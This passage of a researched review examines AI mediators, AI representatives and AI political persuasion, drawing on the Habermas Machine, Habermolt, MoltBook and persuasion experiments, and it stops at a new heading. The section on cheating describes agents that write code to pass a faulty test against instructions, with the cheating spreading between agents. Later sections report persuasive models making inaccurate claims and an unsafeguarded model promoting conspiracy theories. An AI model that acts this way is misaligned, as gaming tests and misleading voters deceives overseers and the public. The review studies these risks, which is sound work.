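- Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew as opposed to assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Its instructions were to stay neutral and keep each reply to two or three sentences.
- Others answered similar questions in writing, without AI.
- The rest watched an unrelated video.

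The researchers scored the discussions on an established index of deliberative quality, which rewards giving reasons, respecting opponents' arguments and looking for common ground. Groups prepared by the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected in writing. About 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the median video group. Compared with the video, writing alone produced no detectable improvement and left people with slightly more extreme positions.

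The gain over the video came from groups whose members disagreed at the start, where it was 0.38 standard deviations. The chatbot made no detectable difference in groups whose members were all on one side. This is encouraging for mediation, which is needed when people disagree.

The same language model that acted as the chatbot also scored the discussions, so its scores might be biased towards the kind of argument it had encouraged people to make. Li and colleagues found that its scores agreed well with those of a different model and with human judgements of 108 messages, which reduces this concern. A larger sample scored by people would be more convincing.

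Participants who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for their opponents, and a better understanding of their reasons, than those who had reflected in writing. Most differences in attitude had disappeared by the end of the discussion. Views on the policies changed by about the same amount in all three conditions, which is some reassurance that the chatbot was not pushing people towards a conclusion, but people who had used it made more of their changes before they met the others. Everyone in a group had prepared in the same way, whereas at a real public meeting most people would probably skip the preparation.

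### Agreeing on something false

The Habermas Machine has no step for checking facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that it looks for common ground among people who are supposed to be informed already, and does nothing to inform them. Tessler and colleagues accept that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. Even their representative assembly left out the expert evidence such assemblies normally hear.

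Fishkin describes a case that shows how much this could matter. In 2011, a random sample of Japanese citizens considered a plan to move public pensions into individual private funds. Support fell from 69% to 29% over a long weekend of balanced information and discussion, in which people came to see how much risk they would bear themselves. A mediator working from the initial opinions would probably have written a popular statement in favour of the plan.

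The DeepMind team replies that a mediator should be one part of a longer process that also includes evidence and expert testimony. This is a good answer if organisers follow it, but they may skip the evidence phase, because it takes a weekend and the 15-minute procedure is attractive largely because it is quick. Organisers could also borrow from the AI facilitator that Córdova and colleagues tested, which argued for another option when a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It did not discourage agreement overall, since groups with the facilitator sent almost 60% more messages of agreement than groups without one.

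Agreement on a question of value, such as how much to spend on parks, cannot be false in the way that agreement on a question of fact can, but it can still be too vague to settle anything.

### When the wording hides the conflict

Suppose three residents want to keep a road open to cars and two want to close it. All five could endorse the statement "Our streets should be safe and easy to get around", but the council would learn nothing from it. A more useful statement would be "We agree that the crossing by the school is dangerous. Three of us would keep the road open and two would close it."

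A system that maximises endorsement may favour vague statements. The DeepMind team warns that using the method with large groups could lead to "short, bland statements that say little of substance". It replies that common ground can include a statement of what the group disagrees about, which people may endorse because it describes the dispute fairly. Outside raters found the statements in the trials informative, but those groups had only about five members.

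*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection that goes further, from Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus and saw some consensus as a precondition for proper discussion. On this view, a machine that optimises for agreement has the wrong goal, even if its statements are detailed. The objection matters more if officials treat the statement as the public's verdict, and less if people treat it as a draft agenda for further argument, which is one use the DeepMind team suggests.

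For larger groups, the team suggests working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which is easier than checking a single summary of 1,000 opinions. But if 100 residents share a view and are spread evenly, each table has only one of them. If the tables' statements leave that view out, it can't return at the higher levels. Organisers could prevent this by passing each table's main objection upwards with its statement.

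### Predicted rankings and real votes

The simulated election uses the model's guesses about how people would vote, and a small error can change the winner. In the example with nine people, suppose the model wrongly predicts B, C, A for one of the four people who rank the statements A, B, C. The path from A to B then has a strength of 5 and the path from B to A has a strength of 6, so B wins.

Random errors would partly cancel out in a large group, but systematic errors would not. The DeepMind team notes that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to explain their views. Those people would formally have an equal vote, but the model would often cast it wrongly. People can also mislead the model by writing opinions they don't hold.

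The participants' real rankings and critiques are important safeguards. However, participants never see the statements the model discards, so they can't rank them. The team suggests showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct any errors. This is practical for five statements but not for 32, unless the software selects only the least certain predictions for review.

Dropping the real vote and relying on simulated people throughout would be riskier. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of AI agents, given the beliefs of real participants, ended in full agreement more often than the real groups did. The experiment covered one kind of reasoning task, so the size of the error may differ for political questions. The problem matters most for designs that rely on AI representatives, such as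 *Habermolt* (2026).

### Reading instead of arguing

People who use the Habermas Machine never have to answer each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in democratic participation. The DeepMind team agrees that private mediation may do little to build trust or empathy, and that a policy people support in principle may be hard to carry out if they don't trust each other.

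The self-reflection trial gives indirect evidence that talking has an effect of its own. Groups that had only watched a video still moved closer together when they talked, and the gap between their most extreme members shrank by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. In the Habermas Machine trials, reading other people's opinions did not reduce division. The two experiments used different measures, countries and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that group discussion would be a harder comparison for the Habermas Machine than any it has been tested against so far.

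Private mediation has advantages too. People can be frank without worrying what the others will think of them, and a confident speaker can't dominate. Participants in the DeepMind trials often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. Private mediation could also include people who would never attend a meeting. In terms of Fishkin's trilemma, the machine could make participation much easier and count everyone's predicted ranking equally, but it does so partly by reducing deliberation to writing, reading and ranking.

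Organisers could combine the two approaches. People could prepare with a chatbot, discuss the question in small groups, and then use a mediator to draft a statement from what they now think. Some evidence supports each part, but the combination would need its own trial.

### What a convener should measure

A city or organisation that tries an AI mediator should randomly assign groups to the AI, a trained human facilitator or an ordinary discussion, and give every group the same time and briefing. Without the ordinary discussions, the convener can't tell whether any effect came from the mediation or just from thinking about a question for an hour.

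Participants should say privately how strongly they endorse the final statement, both on the day and a month later. The convener should report the answers separately for each side of the original disagreement. It would also help to ask people from each side which of the options under consideration the statement supports. If they endorse the same words but name different options, they still disagree and the wording hides it. Independent experts should check any factual claims before the final vote, while participants can still change their minds.

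The convener should compare the predicted rankings with the real ones and check whether the errors are larger for people who write very little or write in a second language. Adding one randomly chosen rejected statement to each real ballot would test the simulated election directly. If people often ranked the rejected statement above the selected ones, the machine would be discarding statements that people want.

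To detect steering, the convener should give some groups a different model or different instructions and compare which options gain support. A shift of 5.5 points, the largest in the charity experiment, could decide a close vote. The convener should also measure participation objectively, such as by each person's share of the words or how often their critique changed the revised statement, because people may feel included when nothing has changed.

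A single town would rarely have enough groups to do all this. Li and colleagues needed about 130 groups in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Conveners would have to agree on measures and pool their results.

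## Sending AI agents to deliberate on people's behalf

An AI mediator replaces the human mediator, but participants still have to write opinions, rank statements and come back to revise them. Fifteen minutes is manageable for one question, but a resident who wanted a say on every planning application and every line of the city budget would have to do this full time. People usually elect representatives to do this work. Some researchers now propose giving each person their own AI representative instead, which could attend every discussion.

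*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes a project that trained models on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election so that they could stand in for individual voters. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) suggests using AI representatives to vote people's shares.

### What makes a representative faithful

An obvious standard is that the agent should say what the person would have said. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that this is too strict in one way and too loose in another. Differences in wording don't matter if they have no effect on the decision, while small errors can build up over several rounds of discussion. They therefore compare outcomes. Suppose a group reaches a decision ω, and gᵢ(ω) is how much person i values it. The agents are faithful if, for every person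 and every decision procedure under consideration,

average gᵢ(ω) with the agents = average gᵢ(ω) with the people themselves.

The formula uses averages because neither people nor models behave identically every time.

Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the idea on data from 2,290 people who had used the Habermas Machine. Their models wrote only each person's critique of the draft statement, and could read the opinion that the person had already written. When the models were trained on other participants' critiques, people's predicted agreement with the revised statement fell little or not at all, even if models wrote every critique. Models without this training did significantly worse. Another model predicted the agreement scores, so nobody knows whether the participants would have endorsed the results.

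The experiment also exposes a weakness in judging faithfulness by outcomes. Replacing one person's critique made little difference to the final statement, whichever model wrote it, apparently because the mediator disregards outlying critiques. If the procedure ignores someone, their agent could write almost anything and still count as faithful. One participant worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model mentioned this worry, but the smaller one only praised the draft. If the mediator would have ignored the worry anyway, an outcome test would rate both critiques the same. The definition reduces this problem by requiring faithfulness under several procedures, but the experiment used only one.

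Deliberation also changes people's minds. In Fishkin's example from Japan, private pension funds lost their majority support over a weekend of discussion. An agent working from its user's stored opinions would probably have backed the funds. To represent a user who changed sides faithfully, it would have had to predict that change.

Jarrett and colleagues intend their models for simulation, for example to test a decision procedure before people use it. They do not advocate replacing human accountability with these models.

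### How Habermolt works

Habermolt is a public website where agents really do deliberate for absent users. Its developers described it in May 2026. It works as follows:

1. The agent interviews its user in a chat and saves what it learns in a text profile, its memory.
2. At intervals that the user chooses, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it considers the profile sufficient. The user can also send it to a particular discussion, in which case it first interviews them on that topic.
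3. The agent writes an opinion of two to four sentences. Its instructions forbid hedging and tell it to admit when the profile gives no clear position.
4. It reads all the opinions and can propose a statement for the whole group.
5. It ranks the proposed statements, and the Schulze rule picks a winner. Discussions have no automatic end, so the winner can change whenever an agent or user changes something.
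6. The user can rewrite or withdraw anything the agent has submitted. A weekly email points out one recent action, usually the one that a language model considers most likely to misrepresent them.

By the time of the report, the site had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, or about 15 opinions per agent. The agents wrote most of these opinions while their users were away.

### Similar opinions and few corrections

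*Habermolt* measures how similar opinions within the same discussion are, using scores like those in the study by Jiang and colleagues. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". This suggests that the agents' opinions came partly from the language model instead of their users.

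The evidence is limited. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may have more distinctive views. The users may also have been a like-minded group. But agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar (0.747). Agents with longer profiles did not write more distinctive opinions either. Many profiles may have had little detail, since the developers counted 200 characters, or about two sentences, as substantial.

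The developers also tested Habermolt's method for producing a group statement against nine alternatives in ten discussions. Two language models judged which statements each agent's user would feel represented by, and rated from 1 to 5 how close each statement came to a usable policy. The table shows the scores for three methods.

| Method | Preferred to the basic summary (judge 1 / judge 2) | Usable as policy (judge 1 / judge 2) |
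|---|---|---|
| One model writes a basic summary | 50% / 50% by definition | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model writes a summary and is told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Habermolt's agents write and rank statements | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |

The developers conclude that a statement can be representative or specific but not both. Their figures only partly support this. Both judges rated Habermolt's statements as the most representative and fairly vague, but they disagreed completely about the specific summary, which one judge rated almost as representative as Habermolt's statements. Nobody asked the users how well the statements represented them, which could have settled the matter.

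The most worrying result is that of 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked at the opinions. When users did object, they often complained that the agent had stated their view too strongly. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted a missing consideration added, and one could not understand the opinion written in their name.

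When a user corrects an agent, the correction usually updates the agent's profile of the user. This affects what the agent does next, but it does not change similar opinions the agent has already submitted elsewhere. Users therefore have more to find and fix as their agents do more for them.

### How well models predict individuals

Habermolt did not directly test whether its agents' opinions matched their users'. The most thorough test of that kind comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. An AI interviewer talked for about two hours with each of 1,052 Americans, who also filled in surveys. The model then predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, without seeing those answers.

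| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People give the same answers only 79.5% of the time when asked again two weeks later, so that is a more reasonable target for an agent than 100%. Agents given both interviews and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and reaching that target. Agents given only a person's age, race, sex and party closed almost none of it, so they hardly represent that person.

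A shorter interview may be enough. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But none of this information helped the model predict how people would divide real money in economic games, where it did no better than assuming everyone would make the average choice. This matters for public decisions, in which people also have to choose between their own interests and other people's.

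Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared it with the same person in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation between person and model was only 0.20, and it was lower still on political subjects. On a measure of how close each answer was to the person's, the model averaged about 75% accuracy, compared with 63% for random answers and 73% for a model that knew nothing about the person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, similarly warns that a low average error does not show that a model has captured an individual.

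The two studies used different models and different measures, so part of the contrast may not be real. Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng and colleagues' checks and found that their best simulations agreed more with the actual person (73%) than with a simulation given no personal information (64%). But General Social Survey questions cover familiar subjects such as religion and trust in institutions, and a person's other survey answers are a good guide to their views on these. Peng and colleagues asked about situations that were new to the model, which is probably closer to what a representative faces when a council proposes something nobody has considered.

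### Errors that add up within a group

Mistakes about individuals would matter less if they cancelled out. Suppose 60 of 100 people support a proposal, and each person's agent votes on their behalf. The agents are 85% accurate, so 15 votes are wrong. If eight supporters' agents vote against the proposal and seven opponents' agents vote for it, 59% of the votes are for it. If all 15 mistakes are supporters' agents voting against it, only 45% are for it, and the group appears to oppose something that most of its members want.

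Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, found one-sided errors of this kind. They gave two models short profiles of real American voters, including race, gender, age, education and ideology, and asked how each person had voted in three presidential elections. For 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right about 85% of voters, and its predicted overall vote share was only 3.1 percentage points off. But it predicted that men were 10.6 points more Republican than they were, and that Native American voters were 13.5 points more Democratic, though the sample had only 89 Native American voters. Across the three elections, it exaggerated the difference between how men and women voted about threefold.

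Asking Claude several times does not help, because it gave the same answer in all five attempts for more than 99% of voters. Asking it to be fair can increase the error, as happened for Native American voters, where an instruction not to under-represent the preferences of the voter's racial community raised it from 12.4 to 25.8 points. Leaving gender out of the profile reduced the largest gender error by 42% without reducing accuracy, but leaving out race made Claude's estimate for Black voters 18.5 points too low. A developer would have to test whether each piece of information helps.

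Richer information reduces some of these differences. In Park and colleagues' study, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 6.9 points with demographic details alone and 2.7 points with interviews and surveys. Equal accuracy is not quite enough, though, because the errors in predicting a group could still all be in the same direction.

Some projects simulate a public without involving real people. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) uses simulated adults with different skills to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, and lists earlier simulations of a universal basic income and of campaigns against vaccine hesitancy. Such simulations could reveal an obvious problem with a policy before it affects anyone. But they are not delegation, because the people they imitate have not appointed anyone and cannot correct what the model attributes to them. *We Need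 Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that governments should not simulate a population without its participation, or treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results.

### What agents do among themselves

Habermolt's agents exchange only short texts and rankings. MoltBook, the social network for AI agents, gives some idea of what happens when agents interact more freely. They can post, comment and vote there, much as people do on Reddit. More than a million agents registered within a week of its launch, according to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026). Meta bought the network in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

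In some respects it looks like a human community. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents. A few agents and posts attracted most of the activity, and interest in a post faded over time, as it does among people. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted the norms of the communities they posted in.

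These patterns are weak evidence that the agents were thinking together. In any system that shows people what is already popular, popular posts can attract still more attention, and this effect was extreme here. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that most of the interaction was a shallow imitation of human exchange. This would fit the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which most posts got no reply.

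It is also unclear how much of the behaviour came from the agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the network as having no human users in the loop, but *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) notes that anyone with the right access key could post as an agent. It also reports that some of the most famous screenshots, which had prompted headlines about conscious machines, came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed. Even genuine agents follow configuration files in which owners set the agents' beliefs, personality and posting habits. *When Agents Talk* (2026) therefore compares them to programmable characters, and reports that people bypassed the checks on agents to run spam campaigns.

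### Will the next growth in intelligence be social?

Evans and colleagues see MoltBook as an early glimpse of the next leap in intelligence, which they expect to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents. They reason by analogy with earlier leaps, which they argue came from new ways of combining minds rather than from better individual brains. Language let each generation build on the knowledge of the last, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member's lifetime. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy that depended on them.

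Their direct evidence is that some models develop internal debates that help them reason, even when developers reward only correct answers. This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but the historical analogy is less convincing as a prediction. The grain accounts were useful because each scribe recorded something the others did not know, in a form they could use. A million agents built on a few similar models, with much the same training data, have far less new information to share with each other.

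Each AI representative could in principle contribute knowledge about its user that the other agents lack. This may be the best argument for delegation as a source of collective intelligence, but it depends on that knowledge reaching the discussion. Opinions on Habermolt were similar, which suggests that much of the agents' knowledge about their users did not reach the discussion there.

Evans and colleagues also argue that correcting one model at a time, as developers do in post-training, cannot control billions of interacting agents. They propose institutions in which some AI systems would check others. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software. Recent experiments support their view of the problem, but show how hard the checking could be.

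### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether AI agents pick up bad behaviour from each other, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests for each problem was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could be honest and submit the correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

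In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier code, marked "accepted" or "rejected". Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The models and their instructions against cheating were the same in both cases.

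Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw these attempts still cheated. Even a rejected cheat showed them code that passed the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better, but mainly if they came before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when it labelled the cheat as accepted.

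Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated from the start. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose to 30% within a few rounds if honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% if they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

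It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to others.

Nobody has shown that AI representatives behave this way in a deliberation, where there is no test to pass. But Habermolt's agents both propose statements and rank them, so they can still compete to win. If an agent saw another agent's statement succeed because it exaggerated a user's views, it might do the same. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how misconduct spreads than of how often it starts. They are still a good reason to test representatives in groups as well as individually.

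### Comparison with elected representatives

People do not individually consent to the politicians who represent them, and many voted for someone else. But they know who the representative is, and an election gives that person a limited role for a limited time. Habermolt's users consent more clearly, by choosing to have an agent, but their consent is very general because the agent decides which discussions to join. Someone who talked to it about animal welfare may not expect it to take a position on nuclear weapons. Asking users for permission on each subject would help, but it would take up some of the time that delegation saves.

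A Habermolt user can change their agent's opinion in a minute, while a voter may have to wait years to replace a politician. But other people help voters keep watch on politicians. Journalists report politicians' votes and opponents publicise their mistakes, which helps even voters who pay little attention. Nobody has much reason to investigate what one person's agent wrote about parking, so the user is often the only person who could spot a mistake. Fewer than one in ten Habermolt users ever corrected anything.

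Accountability is even weaker. A politician who breaks a promise has to explain it and may lose office, but an agent holds no office. The people who chose the model and wrote its instructions could answer for it, but its user did not elect them. A fault in a widely used model could also misrepresent people everywhere in the same direction, while one bad politician misrepresents only one district.

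Elected representatives also hear evidence, bargain and sometimes vote against local opinion, then defend the decision, which a faithful copy of their voters could not do. An AI representative might hear evidence and bargain, but its user would need to find out why it had changed position and be able to overrule it before the result counted. For now, it seems more reasonable to let agents follow discussions and draft opinions than to let them cast binding votes.

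### How to detect an unfaithful agent

The most direct test is for the platform to regularly pick a question that the agent has answered, ask the user for their own opinion and ranking before showing the agent's, and compare the two. The platform should also repeat some questions two weeks later to measure how often users agree with themselves, because an agent can't be expected to agree with them more often than that. It should also compare the agent with a baseline that gives everybody the most common answer. On the General Social Survey, an agent that was right 60% of the time would have done no better than this baseline.

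Another test, which takes none of the user's time, is to run the same agent with an empty profile and again with a stranger's. If it writes much the same opinion each time, the opinion comes from the model, not the user. Asking the agent questions the profile doesn't cover would show whether it admits that it doesn't know, as Habermolt's instructions require.

For each group, the platform should count the agents' errors in each direction. If agents get about 15% of votes wrong, a random sample of about 120 people from each group would usually be enough to detect a 10-point shift. The platform could also rerun some discussions with people's own opinions and rankings to see whether a different statement wins. It should check people with unusual views separately, because their agents might misrepresent them without changing any result.

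A platform could test whether users check their agents, provided they agreed in advance to occasional tests. It would deliberately misstate each user's opinion in the weekly email, keep the false opinion out of the discussion, and count how many users objected. If most didn't object, the platform could not treat their silence as approval of anything else their agents had written.

Finally, the platform should compare what an agent writes alone with what it writes after seeing other agents' contributions. A change in position may be acceptable, since the same arguments might have persuaded the user. To check this, the agent should record which argument changed its position, and the platform should ask a sample of users whether that argument would have convinced them.

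## Persuasion and fabricated consensus

A deliberation can follow fair rules and still give a bad result if somebody has tampered with the opinions that go into it. One way is to change what people think. Another is to change what they believe others think, for example by inventing several hundred residents who object to a bypass. Invented residents can affect a decision even if their arguments convince nobody, because people take widespread opinions seriously and officials count them. Researchers have measured AI persuasion in large experiments, but much of what they say about invented crowds is still a forecast.

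### What makes an AI persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talk with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared the final ratings with a control group's. The table shows how much each change to the AI added to its effect in the study.

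| Change | Effect without it (points) | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training for persuasion, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Post-training for persuasion, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

For the post-training in the table, a second model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The study's best-known figures are gains in persuasiveness of up to 51% from post-training and 27% from prompting. The average post-training gain for open models was about 32%.

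Bigger models were more persuasive overall, but among commercial models size made no reliable difference. Two versions of GPT-4o with different post-training differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than twice the gain predicted from using ten times the computing power. Post-training for persuasion raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not keep persuasive AI away from groups with small budgets. Tailoring arguments to individuals, which many people fear, added less than half a point.

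The most persuasive settings were also less accurate. The researchers rated 466,769 claims using software they had checked against professional fact-checkers, and 81% were accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Persuasion rose by about 0.3 points with each additional claim, and changes that made a model more persuasive usually made it produce more claims. A model pushed to make more claims probably runs out of well-supported ones.

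Falsehood itself did not seem to make the models more persuasive. One model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI with the most persuasive combination of settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (nearly 30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition.

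Facts do not make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to four companies' models, and GPT-4.1 became less persuasive, raising support for its side by 12.7 percentage points with the instruction and 17.1 points without it. On average, the models were more persuasive than a campaign video. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition was 20.3 points higher than in a control group after a chat, and 13.5 points higher after the video. But the video lasted only 30–60 seconds, while the chatbot's side of a typical conversation was more than 600 words, so a campaign that struggles to get voters' attention might still prefer the video.

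### Voters and expert persuaders

A companion study in *Nature*, by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested whether an AI could change support for candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the favoured candidate rose by about 2–3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. People who had opposed the candidate moved most. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris. The effect exceeded ten points on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, perhaps because fewer people had firm views about it.

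Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which typically changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The two measures are not equivalent, because someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 23 will still vote for the opponent. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so they may have been more guarded than usual.

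Across countries and models, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told all of them to stay factual. If both sides in a campaign used the same model, one side's voters could end up worse informed.

Newer models can out-persuade skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in text conversations about British policy. Ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI shifted them by about 13. Coaching did not significantly improve the debaters' results. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, which cut its claims from about 37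 per conversation to 12. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy, since whether they felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of a persuader's claims that were false.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. A single conversation shortly before a vote could therefore matter more than one early in a long deliberation. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

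AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues report that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. They found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. A safety test that measures only opinions could therefore miss a model that is good at getting people to sign petitions.

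### Reaching people outside an experiment

Researchers paid the people in these studies to take part. The disinformation researcher Ethan Porter told The Spokesman-Review that outside a study it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage" with such chatbots. Campaigns are now trying to engage voters this way. An AI assistant texted undecided voters before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns doing the same before the November midterms.

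The response rates support Porter. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner in one texting company reports that about 5–10% of people answer, and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. So only 0.5–2% of recipients have anything like the conversations in the experiments. If 2% of recipients each moved by three points and the rest didn't move, the average shift across all recipients would be 0.06 points. The people who reply may also be unusually interested in politics and already have firm opinions.

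Companies whose assistants people already use have much less trouble reaching them. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were asking chatbots about the midterms, and that the chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. These users start the conversation themselves and can come back every day. A slight slant in a popular assistant, intended or not, could therefore influence more people than a campaign's most persuasive chatbot.

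### Correcting false beliefs, and spreading them

The same abilities can help people. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a short conversation with a language model substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect lasted at least two months. Well-known conspiracy theories are a favourable test because people have spent years collecting evidence against them.

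In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case. They recruited believers within days of the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, when reliable information was scarce. Among those who discussed the conspiracy theory with the AI, belief fell about seven points more on a 100-point scale than among people who talked to the AI about something else, and about six points more than among people who read a list of known facts. After the Trump shooting, the model relied less on evidence and more on advising people to wait for it.

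It was less clear whether the benefits lasted. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people from the debunking group were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. After the Kirk killing, a similar follow-up about a church shooting found no significant effect, though a general measure of conspiracy belief was 3.3 points lower.

An AI can also strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version had similar effects. People also rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it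 was misleading them.

The researchers then told the model to use only accurate information. This cut the increase in belief to about 4.6 points but left debunking roughly as effective as before, so developers can make a model better at correcting false beliefs than at spreading them. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. The 4.6-point increase is still a concern because a one-sided selection of accurate facts can mislead. The instruction also doesn't protect against someone who runs their own open model.

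In this study, people believed the theory less than they had at the start after a second conversation in which an AI rebutted the false claims. But the researchers knew who had been misled and which claims to correct, which usually nobody knows in ordinary life.

### Inventing a crowd

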